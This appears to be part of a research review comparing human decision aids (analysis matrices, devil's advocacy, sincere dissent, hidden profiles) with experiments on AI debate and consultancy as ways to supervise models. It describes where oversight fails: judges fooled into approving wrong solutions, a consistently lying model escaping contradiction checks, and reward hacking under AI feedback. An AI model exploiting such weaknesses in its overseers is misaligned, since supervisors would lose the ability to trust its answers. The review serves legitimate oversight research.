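Defenders of the method can argue that nobody has tested it properly. The participants in the battleship exercise learned it from an emailed tutorial, and the session took two hours or less. The British analysts had half a day of training and an average of 14 months' experience. Most did not follow the instructions. Only five of the 25 counted inconsistent evidence alone, while 19 counted consistent evidence as well, and only one applied the rating scale consistently.

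This reply is partly right. The experimenters also supplied the hypotheses, so neither study tested the first step, in which people with different backgrounds try to think of every possibility. A long review by a well-trained team with time to look for new evidence remains untested.

But the organisation's own trainers normally gave this half-day course, so the results fairly indicate what agencies get from it. Following the rule more strictly might not help much either, since the 19 analysts who counted supporting evidence were correcting a real flaw in it. Dhami and colleagues add that real intelligence problems are less clear-cut than the tribe problem, and they see no reason why a method that fails on the tribe problem should succeed on them. They also cite a study in which army intelligence officers resisted using the method even after training and repeated instructions.

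### Imagining the opposite result

A single question is a simpler aid than a matrix. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave students with strong views on the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they do not. In earlier work, people who read such a pair had judged the study they agreed with to be better designed, and had become more convinced of their original view.

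The researchers told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if the same methods had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced bias more than the first, both in this experiment and in another in which people chose questions to test an impression of someone's personality.

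People who read evidence in a slanted way usually believe they are already being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing new to do. Asking how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite gives them something specific to do. For example, if a supporter of the death penalty realizes they would have dismissed a comparison of two badly matched states had it gone the other way, they can see that the comparison is weak whatever its result.

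The same question would help in the illness case. An official who dismisses the other towns' figures as unreliable could ask whether they would have seemed unreliable if they had shown no rise. But this only corrects how the official weighs the available evidence, and would not lead anyone to think of the freezer or a new recording rule. The experiment compared two instructions given to people working alone, without advocates.

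### The blind spots of a single team

Heuer warned that people are rather poor at thinking of all the possible explanations, so he wanted a group to do it. A group helps only if its members think of different things. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of thinking of the recording rule. If three reviewers think independently, there is a 66% chance that at least one of them will think of it. The chance may be little better than 30% if all three trained in the same health department and tend to think of the same causes.

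Members of a team can also favour the same hypothesis. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment by Convertino and others (2008) in which nine three-person groups of students used a collaborative version of Heuer's method. The early evidence favoured one hypothesis, and the later evidence offset it. Every kind of group showed confirmation bias, but it was stronger in groups whose members had started with similar beliefs. Nine groups are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that using a shared matrix does not remove the bias that comes from similar initial beliefs.

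Members of a team also stop searching at the same time. A team that happened to examine the cluster and the furnace first would be 89% confident in the factory and might reasonably stop there. Every member would have seen the same two pieces of evidence, so no one would have a reason to continue. The law students who acted as neutral attorneys probably stopped in a similar way, while advocates with weak cases kept buying facts.

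### Appointing someone to object

Organisations often try to get the benefits of having an opponent without setting up a second team. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, compared three ways for a group of business students to analyse a company's problems. In devil's advocacy, part of the group makes a recommendation and the rest criticise it. In dialectical inquiry, the rest must also build a rival recommendation from opposite assumptions, and the two sides then debate. In the consensus procedure, everyone discusses the case freely until they agree.

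Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy, probably because its second subgroup had to say what else might be true as well as what was wrong with the first answer. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to accept the decision and keener to work together again.

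The consensus groups are closer to symmetric review than anything in the AI experiments, because a single team considered the question without assigned sides. But they had no rule for testing every option by the same standard. Business cases also have no answer key, so "better" meant that raters thought more highly of the recommendations. A recommendation that seems thoroughly argued may impress them even if it would fail in practice.

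*Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) is a meta-analysis of the earlier experiments. Devil's advocacy did better than giving decision makers an expert's recommendation with no challenge to it. Dialectical inquiry had no reliable advantage over either. The expert in these experiments is much like the adviser in open consultancy, so the meta-analysis mainly supports the claim that criticism helps when the alternative is one unopposed adviser.

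### Sincere and assigned dissent

A devil's advocate may be easy to ignore because everyone knows the objections are assigned. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with groups in which one member played devil's advocate. Sincere dissent stimulated more and better solutions than any of the three versions of the role tested. In a companion experiment, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (Nemeth, Connell and colleagues, 2001), people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for the view they already held. They may have felt that they had considered the other side enough by listening to the objections.

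It is rational to partly discount an assigned objector. Suppose a group is 80% confident in its answer, and that a thoughtful colleague would sincerely object 60% of the time if the answer were wrong and 20% of the time if it were right. Such an objection is three times as probable if the group is wrong, so the group's confidence should fall to 57% before the colleague has given any reasons. An appointed critic objects whether the group is right or wrong, so the objection itself has a likelihood ratio of 1. Only the critic's arguments can count as evidence, and it is a mistake to discount them too.

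Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, measured how real disagreement and devil's advocacy affect a group's search for information. They put 201 managers and other employees into groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Groups tended to look for information that supported the option they favoured, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did.

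Confidence explained part of the difference. People who knew that a colleague had reached another conclusion were less sure of their own, so they had more reason to look at evidence on both sides. An appointed critic gave them less reason to doubt their conclusion. This fits the mock-trial finding that advocates searched harder when they expected to lose. But the experiment measured how balanced the search was, and a more balanced search does not guarantee a more accurate verdict.

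These results favour choosing members who already disagree over appointing a critic from a group that agrees. An organisation can do this only if such people exist and it can find them. In the illness case, nobody would sincerely argue for the recording rule until someone had thought of it.

### When the facts are spread across the group

Sometimes every member agrees, and every member is wrong, because each holds only part of the evidence. Suppose three investigators all know about the cluster and the new furnace. One also knows about the other towns, another about the flat hospital admissions and the third about the blood samples. Using the likelihood ratios from the illness case, each calculates the probability that the factory is to blame:

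knows about the towns: 4 × 2 × 1/3 = 8/3, or 73%

knows about the admissions: 4 × 2 × 1/2 = 4, or 80%

knows about the samples: 4 × 2 × 1/4 = 2, or 67%

All three favour the factory, but pooling the five pieces would lower the probability to 25%. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Groups often miss the right answer because they mostly discuss facts everyone already knew. Looking for a sincere dissenter would not help, since there is none.

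In *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) had each member of some groups represent one of the options. An investigator who has to speak for better testing has a reason to ask the others for supporting facts, and all three private facts support it. Groups that used this procedure discussed more facts than groups that talked freely, including more private facts, which only one member knew. They brought up still more private facts as they gained experience with such tasks, while the free-discussion groups did not.

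Their decisions did not improve significantly with that experience. People can hear a fact without giving it proper weight. An investigator who arrived 80% confident in the factory explanation, for example, may mention the flat admissions and then explain them away. Greitemeyer and colleagues compared assigned options with unstructured discussion. A closer comparison would be with a group that lists every member's evidence before anyone states a view and then rates each item against every option, as in Heuer's second and third steps. Such a group could bring out the private facts without giving anyone a side to defend.

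## Experiments in which people judge AI debates

Early experiments on AI debate mostly used reading-comprehension questions about a story that the judge had not read. The debaters could therefore see evidence that the judge could not, which is called an information asymmetry. According to a review by Carro and colleagues, debates of one or two turns did not help people answer such questions, but debates did better than consultancy once the debaters could quote the hidden text. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% of the time after consultancy. If the two methods were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large only 4% of the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then had AI models debate. Their human judges were right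 up to 88% of the time, and judges did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

The first AI debaters had been much less useful. Michael and colleagues also tested them, and judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. The AI debaters quoted the story less than half as densely as people did, and 35% of what they quoted was text they had already quoted. Judges gave them 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with the opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. Judges who heard both sides did no better than judges who heard one, which suggests that a second side is of little use if it brings no new evidence. But the AI consultants also argued badly for wrong answers, which made it easier for judges to do well in AI consultancies.

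### Claims about COVID-19 and climate change

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman and colleagues, used factual claims on which people have strong opinions, unlike the plots of unread stories. The researchers recruited Americans with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and asked them to judge claims about it with help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Two copies of the model argued in each debate, and one copy defended an assigned answer in each consultancy. A second set of claims concerned climate change.

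Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, by about 10 percentage points on COVID-19 claims and 4 on climate claims. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate. On the COVID-19 claims, the accuracy gain was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptical judges.

These figures are weak evidence that debate helps mainstream judges more than sceptics. Chance would produce a difference this large between the groups' gains 13% of the time. The two groups were also about equally accurate after debates, and their gains differed because mainstream judges did worse after consultancy. Judges overall were right about 70% of the time after debates, so the gains imply that mainstream judges were right roughly 55% of the time with a consultant and sceptics roughly 65%. It is hard to see why mainstream views would be a handicap with one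 adviser but not with two.

The experiment also does not show whether debate helped because the debaters opposed each other or because judges saw the case for both answers, since only the judges in debates saw both. The debaters did attack each other, and two AI models that classified the arguments found that debaters pointed to conflicting evidence on about 67% of claims, compared with 43% to 56% for consultants. But Rahman and colleagues had no condition like the double consultancy of Arnesen and colleagues, in which judges read both cases without the attacks.

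### Little-known facts about science

Carro and colleagues chose claims on which people's opinions are weak. They took ten developments in science and technology, such as controlled nuclear fusion and the first images of a black hole, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. Participants first said whether the development had happened, then chose between two statements about a detail of it and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

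After that, participants in the debate condition read three rounds of argument between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Those in the consultancy condition spent three rounds questioning a single copy that defended an assigned statement. Everyone then chose again. Across five experiments, the researchers kept 507 of about 690 participants. They excluded people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and dropped others at random to balance the numbers who started with true and false beliefs about the development.

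Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and did not improve with consultancy. The table gives the numbers of people behind both results.

| Condition and initial belief about the development | Judges | Right before | Changed to right | Changed to wrong | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 29 | 6 | 2 | 33 |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 |
| **Debate, total** | 92 | 38 | 19 | 4 | 53 |
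| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 29 | 10 | 11 | 28 |
| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| **Consultancy, total** | 80 | 41 | 16 | 18 | 39 |

The main result therefore comes from 23 people who changed their minds after a debate, 19 of them towards the truth. If debates had no tendency to favour the truth, a split that lopsided would occur about 0.3% of the time. Carro and colleagues report 2.8% because they corrected for having run many tests.

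Consultancy changed more minds than debate did (34 out of 80), but about as many changed to the wrong answer as to the right one, so people were no more accurate overall. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate. After debates, more confident judgments were more likely to be right. In the debate and group-discussion experiments combined, 75% of judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 were right, compared with 61% of all judgments after the debate. Only 28% of judgments were that confident.

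### The unequal starting points

The debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group, so its gain needs careful interpretation. People who forgot everything and tossed a coin after the debate would have improved from 41% to about 50%. The final 57.6% is not reliably better than that, since 92 coin tosses would land at least as far from half about 17% of the time. The final scores were 53 out of 92 for debate and 39 out of 80 for consultancy, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. Comparing how much each group changed gives stronger evidence, because chance would produce a difference at least that large only about 3% of the time, before any correction for multiple tests. However, the debate group's low start tilts that comparison in favor of debate.

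Comparing how often judges abandoned right and wrong answers largely removes this problem, because judges who answered at random would abandon both at the same rate. After debates, 35% of the judges who had started with the wrong answer switched, compared with 11% of those who had started with the right one. After consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%. So debate did move judges towards the truth, and the low starting score does not explain the whole gain.

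The debate condition's low starting accuracy came almost entirely from people with false beliefs about the development, who initially chose the right statement 20% of the time, compared with 37.5% in consultancy. People with true beliefs started at similar accuracy, 62% in debate and 60% in consultancy. The comparison is fairer among them, but debate's net gain in this group was only four people out of 47.

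The debate and consultancy conditions also differed in ways unrelated to the number of sides. Consultancy judges could ask questions, while debate judges could only read. Debate judges earned an average of £16.93 an hour and consultancy judges £11.48, partly because the researchers adjusted the pay as they learned how long the tasks took. The higher pay may have made debate judges more attentive.

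Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then judged a different statement about the same development. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who judged the statement they had read about, and Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But 58.4% is not reliably better than guessing, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better for those who judged a different statement. A larger experiment could easily show that much of the benefit disappears when people judge a statement other than the one debated.

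### What the debates were about

The claims probably made it easier for the honest side to win. For example, one true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false alternative was that the government paid for exploratory research and then turned to other priorities because such flights were not viable.

To stop the two debaters from drifting into agreement, Carro and colleagues required each to argue from a general position on the subject, so the dishonest debater had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Its opponent mentioned Concorde. A reader who had heard of Concorde could then decide the debate without following any rebuttal.

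A debate can help by bringing up a fact that the judge recognises. In that case, most of the benefit comes from hearing the honest side at all, and a consultant assigned to the true statement would have mentioned Concorde too. Disputes between experts are seldom this easy to settle. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no expert in the relevant fields checked them. The statement about exploratory research is partly true, since the United States funded the development of a supersonic airliner before cancelling the project in 1971.

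Judges respond to style as well as facts, even when an opponent is there to object. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 369 people in which one side's style of presentation moved verdicts about 9 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

### Who benefits from a debate

The two studies of prior beliefs had opposite results. Rahman and colleagues found the larger gain among people with mainstream views. Carro and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 24 points among people with false beliefs about the development and by 9 points among people with true ones. Their result is closer to the 1972 finding that hearing two presenters weakened the influence of earlier beliefs. But people with false beliefs had more room to improve, and neither group's gain is statistically significant on its own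 after correction.

The studies also made different comparisons. Rahman and colleagues compared people who had seen a debate with people who had seen a consultant, while Carro and colleagues compared the same people before and after. Beliefs about whether vaccines work are tied to politics and to personal experience of the pandemic, so they may also be harder to change by argument than beliefs about whether anyone has photographed a black hole. Neither study varied the strength of the belief while keeping the claim the same, so nobody can yet tell which of these differences matters.

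In both studies, prior beliefs limited what debate could achieve. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate corrected many people who began with a false belief, but as a group they were still right less than half the time afterward in every version, including those with several judges.

### Three judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also examined how judges would have done if they had voted in panels. They took 216 people who had made their judgments individually and sorted them into 72 groups of three, matching people who had read the same debate. They then counted the votes each group would have cast before and after reading the debate.

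When each judge had one vote, the share of groups with the right answer rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it (from 31 groups to 45). When more confident judges had more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (from 33 groups to 47). Chance would produce each gain 2.8% of the time, after correction. Weighted voting gave the highest accuracy of any method tested on people, but it led simple voting by only two groups, the same as before the debate. The experiment gives good reason to combine several judges' opinions, but it doesn't strongly favor either voting rule.

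Voting cannot remove an error that most of the voters share. In half of the groups, most members had false beliefs about the development. With weighted votes, these groups improved from 19% to 44% and the others from 72% to 86%, so the overall figure of 65.3% is an average of two very different results. An organiser who does not know the answer would not know which kind of group they had.

Discussing the claim after the debate did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In one experiment, groups read the debate and then discussed the claim for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after the debate and was 62% after the discussion, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person discussed the claim with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 50% before the debate to 54% after it and 57%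 after the discussion, but the whole increase could be due to chance.

### AI models in place of biased people

Researchers could test many more debates if AI models could stand in for people with particular beliefs. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of their human judges, including age, education, politics and views on COVID-19. With these personas, GPT-4o was right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. Human judges were right in 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona in 69.8%. In every version, AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy, by as much as 19 points for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

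The persona-based judges were more accurate than the people they imitated, which is odd for stand-ins for biased people. When both groups judged the same debates, they agreed on 66% of verdicts. Two judges with these levels of accuracy would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the people slightly more often, at 68%. The personas raised accuracy but did little to reproduce how particular people judge debates.

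Carro and colleagues tried a similar approach and got a different result. They told Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, to hold either the true or the false general belief about each development. Debate then moved its judgments slightly further toward that belief. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. Consultancy moved accuracy closer to 50% in both cases, from 92% to 75% with a true belief and from 11% to 21% with a false one.

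The consultancy result is what we would expect if the judge partly deferred to an adviser who is right half the time. The debate result is similar to what happens when a person reads mixed evidence and remembers the half that agrees with them. The shifts after debate were small enough to be due to chance, but the model shifted further in the same directions when it then judged a different statement.

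Other models behaved differently. Given a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% after debate, while GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%. The instructions told each model to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate supplied good enough reasons. Some of the differences may therefore reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions rather than how well it weighs arguments.

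When the AI judges had no assigned belief, they answered most questions correctly without debate, and debate had mixed effects, as in experiments with AI judges on code and mathematics. Accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4. The small open model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72% to 48%, about the level of chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. It may help less when judges already have the facts and must revise an assigned belief.

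The AI judges were right about 80% of the time on average before seeing any debate, while people who read debates between two copies of a stronger model were right 58% of the time. A person would have done much better by asking one of the AI judges and accepting its answer. Debate is meant for supervising models that might not answer honestly, so this result does not make it pointless.

### Both arguments without a debate

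The baseline in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) was open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses its own answer. The researchers gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Everyone could question OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and knew that it was usually but not always right. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right on three of the four.

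Half of the participants also read two AI-written arguments before the conversation, one for each answer. The arguments did not respond to each other. These participants were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. A participant who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 75%.

Seeing both arguments made people less deferential to the model. Between their first and final judgments, participants who read both arguments multiplied their odds in favour of the model's answer by 2.9 on average, compared with 5.0 for the others. An answer from an adviser who is right 75% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 3, so the first group's average shift was about right for someone with no other evidence, and the second group's was too large.

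The effect on accuracy depended on whether the model was right. On the quarter of questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than people who had not. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the result needs replicating, but the difference was too large to attribute easily to chance.

The first group's probabilities were nevertheless worse overall. Their Brier score, which measures the squared distance between stated probabilities and the truth (lower is better), was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the other group. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the other group's greater confidence in a model that was usually right. The ranking could reverse with a less reliable model.

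The two written arguments contained no rebuttals, so any help they gave judges came from seeing both sides. Among the experiments in which an AI system argues, this condition comes closest to symmetric review. Judges saw a case for each answer and could then question a model about either one. But the arguments aimed to persuade, and no step rated the evidence for both answers by a common standard. An AI adviser could do that fairly easily, for example by filling in a matrix like the one Heuer proposed.

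Participants sometimes reached the right answer by questioning a model that had no opponent. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant gave the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant drew contradictory statements from the model, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model simply gave the right answer this time. Catching contradictions works on a confused model, but it would fail if a model lied consistently, because there would be no contradictions to catch.

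Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which a supervision method had beaten open consultancy with a leading modern AI model as the adviser. Carro and colleagues' later experiment does not change this, because its consultant also defended an assigned answer. The choice of baseline will matter more as models improve. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so were less accurate when the researchers assigned the consultant's side. Debate's lead over consultancy with assigned answers could therefore grow even if debates got no better.

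### Researching the question without an advocate

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to research 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes online for each. The freelancers first read GPT-4's answer and reasoning. These answers were right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received GPT-4's list of suggested lines of research.

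The suggestions resembled part of a symmetric review, because they could direct attention to both answers. For a question about which of two Lojban sentences was the better translation, the list included a suggestion to look up the key word in each. People who received such lists were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. Experts who checked the suggestions thought only about 40% were likely to help a non-expert. The test is therefore better evidence about poor guidance than about even-handed guidance in general.

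Doing their own research tended to make participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among the later participants, who received an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any one of the model's claims made people more confident in its conclusion. In the Lojban example, someone might confirm that the model had translated "at the funeral" correctly and then trust it more on the disputed word. Seeing a proposed answer first can bias people's research even when they have no stake in whether it is right.

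Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer. Nobody argued a side to them, so they come closer to a symmetric review team than anyone else in these experiments. But they worked alone and had no set method for comparing the answers. They were right 73% of the time on average, the same as people who had seen GPT-4's answer, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of them.

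The average comes from only ten people, who were not part of the random assignment, so it could easily be several points too high or too low. The narrow spread in the main study still suggests that participants may have mostly accepted GPT-4's answers. That would bring their accuracy close to GPT-4's, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones. A debate might have given the strong researchers more reason to doubt GPT-4 when it was wrong, but the study had no debate condition.

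## Experiments in which AI systems judge and train AI debaters

AI models can also serve as judges, which lets researchers run thousands of debates and use the verdicts to train the debaters. In an early experiment, Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions from each of nine test sets. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model now more than two years old, argued for the answers, and four models of equal or lower ability judged the arguments. On every type of task, debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy with assigned answers.

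Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with a more demanding baseline, the judge answering alone. When questions concerned an article that only the debaters could read, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. On questions about mathematics, science and logic, where the judge and the debaters saw the same information, debate helped little or not at all. GPT-3.5 gained from it, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable change, and the other two judges did better alone, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself. Much of debate's early success therefore came from debaters quoting text that the judge did not have.

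In another comparison, one debater argued for the answer it would have chosen, and its opponent had to defend the other answer. Judges noticed wrong choices much more often than under open consultancy, but accepted right ones somewhat less often. The net effect depends on how often the first debater is wrong. For example, an opponent might lower the judge's accuracy by 5 points when the chosen answer is right and raise it by 25 points when it is wrong. The two effects would almost cancel (−4.2 and +4.0 points) if the choice were right 84% of the time, as Gemini's was on the text questions without a hidden article. If the choice were right half the time, the same opponent would add 10 points. In the actual experiment, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with and without an opponent on those text questions, and weaker judges were less accurate with one.

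### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues gave the second debater a different task. The first debater, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argues for its solution. The second, the critic, decides whether the solution is right and argues for that verdict. A weaker model, which can see the whole problem, then judges whether the solution is right. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy by the same proposer.

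Their measure, macro-F1, is the average of two scores. The score for right solutions combines the share of them that the judge approved with the share of its approvals that were right. The score for wrong solutions does the same for rejections. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41 out of 100.

The table gives the results for the five pairs of models. The last two columns, which come from a review of transcripts, show how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict.

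| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from the critic (macro-F1 points) | Judge checks, without critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
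| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are too large to attribute to chance, although the first fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. The other two results are indistinguishable from zero.

Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right solutions they rejected hardly changed. Macro-F1 can rise merely because a judge rejects more solutions, whether right or wrong. In the example above, a judge who tossed a coin would score 48, which is 7 points more than the judge who approved everything. But these judges had not merely become more inclined to reject solutions, because they would then have rejected more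 right ones too.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims. They tested the first condition by comparing the critic's verdicts with those of a judge who saw only the proposer's opening answer. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, so the judge had little to learn from it. Judges in those pairs also did less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and they tended to summarise its objections as if they were testimony.

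Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in the pairs that did not benefit, so this more obvious explanation does not explain why the others did. A critic may therefore be very good at finding errors and still not help a judge who finds them equally well.

Five pairs are too few to establish the rule. A trait present in three of the five pairs has a one in ten chance of matching the three that benefited by coincidence, and the researchers looked at several traits. No pair met only one of the two conditions, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable, and general ability might explain both the checking and the gains. In every pair, the critic and judge were models from the same company and may have shared blind spots.

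In the pairs that benefited, judges who had heard the critic scored within 3 points of the critic, so someone who trusted the critic could have used its verdict without a judge. A separate judge might still protect against a dishonest critic, but the researchers did not test this, because they let each critic argue for the verdict it believed.

This critic was more like a second reviewer than an advocate, because it had no assigned side and had not been trained with rewards for winning. The result is therefore at least as much evidence for independent review as for adversarial debate. It shows that a proposer paired with a critic like this does better than an unopposed proposer, but not whether a critic who had to attack every solution would have done better or worse.

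In the three pairs that gained, one critique was enough, and judges reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. This is probably because a good objection to a program is easy to test. If the critic names an input on which the program fails, a judge can confirm the failure by tracing the program through that input, and further argument cannot change the result. When the researchers replaced the critic with a second supporter, giving judges of code two independent consultants, the judges did less well.

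### When both answers are wrong

Debate did much worse in an earlier experiment, which Elasky and Nakasako published in February 2026. Two debaters each wrote their own solution to a problem and defended it. The judge could decide that both solutions were right, only one, or neither. In the comparison condition, a form of double consultancy, the debaters defended their solutions in separate speeches. In a third condition, the judge saw only the two solutions.

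In a test on programming problems, GPT-5-mini models were the debaters and the smaller GPT-5-nano was the judge. The judge approved 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no arguments, 39% after separate speeches and 90% after a debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdict was right in 62% of cases after separate speeches and 11% after debates. Separate speeches changed 4.6% of the verdicts it had given without arguments. Debates changed 21%, and about three-quarters of those changes were for the worse.

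Elasky and Nakasako think that the judge sees two rivals answering each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right. Likelihood ratios show why this is a mistake. Suppose that a judge in the illness case starts by giving the factory a probability of 40%, better testing 40% and some other cause 20%. Each advocate then makes a strong criticism of the other's explanation. Each criticism is four times as probable if the explanation it attacks is false. The criticism of the factory explanation supports both better testing and the other cause, and the criticism of better testing supports both the factory and the other cause:

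factory: 0.4 × 1 × 4 = 1.6

better testing: 0.4 × 4 × 1 = 1.6

another cause: 0.2 × 4 × 4 = 3.2

Both criticisms make the other cause more likely, so its probability should rise from 20% to 50%. A judge who assumes that one of the two advocates must be right leaves out this third possibility and considers the two equally likely to be right.

The replies can then hide the effect of the criticisms. If an advocate can produce a fluent reply whether or not its explanation is true, the reply has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the judge's estimate. A judge who lets each reply cancel the criticism it answers will go back to giving the other cause a probability of 20%, and an 80% probability that one of the advocates is right. Neither advocate has a reason to correct this, since neither wins if both are wrong.

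The later proposer-critic format avoids the problem because its two positions are that the solution is right and that it is wrong, and one of those must be true. An organiser could frame a factual dispute in the same way, with one side arguing that the factory caused the illness and the other arguing only that it did not. The judge could then reject the factory explanation without accepting better testing as the explanation. The disadvantage is that nobody has to say what did cause the illness if the factory did not.

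The choice of format does not fully explain why the two experiments had such different results, because the February experiment also included debates with one proposer and one critic. Debate did worse than consultancy in five of the eight conditions with that format and in six of the eight with two proposers. In the other five conditions, it tied in four and did better in one. Judges generally did as well or better when they saw only the solutions. The February models were smaller, which is consistent with the later finding that a judge must be able to check the claims it is given.

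The 11% figure applies to a minority of cases, since both solutions were right in 82% of the programming rounds. But a supervisor most needs a warning when every available answer is wrong, which is also when the people running the debate are least likely to know they need one.

### Training debaters to win

In the experiments described so far, researchers gave instructions to existing models. Arnesen and colleagues instead trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates over questions about stories that the judge could not read. The training rewarded the model only for winning the judge's verdict, but it also raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge brought no such gain.

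After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as before, while consultants quoted less. By the end, 98% of the quotations in the consultants' second speech repeated those in their first. The debaters' techniques also worked on a different judge, while the consultants' transferred much less well. Debaters probably had more reason to find good quotations because an unsupported claim looks weak beside an opponent's well-documented one.

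Averaged over the course of training, judges were right 68% of the time with a single consultant, 72% when the researchers averaged a judge's separate responses to two consultants, one arguing each side, 75% with double consultancy, and 77% with debate. Even the 2-point difference between double consultancy and debate may not come from rebuttal, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not.

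*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by a team at Google DeepMind, moved from hidden stories to competition mathematics, where the judge sees the whole problem. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model learns to produce whatever an AI judge scores highly. The experiment worked as follows:

1. A proposer writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. A critic, which is the same model with different instructions, writes a short critique.
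3. A weaker model, which does not change during training, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the share against.
5. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward in either role.

The main comparison was with a proposer trained on the same judge's approval but without a critic, which resembles open consultancy. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results, except in a separate run that trained a proposer directly on the right answers.

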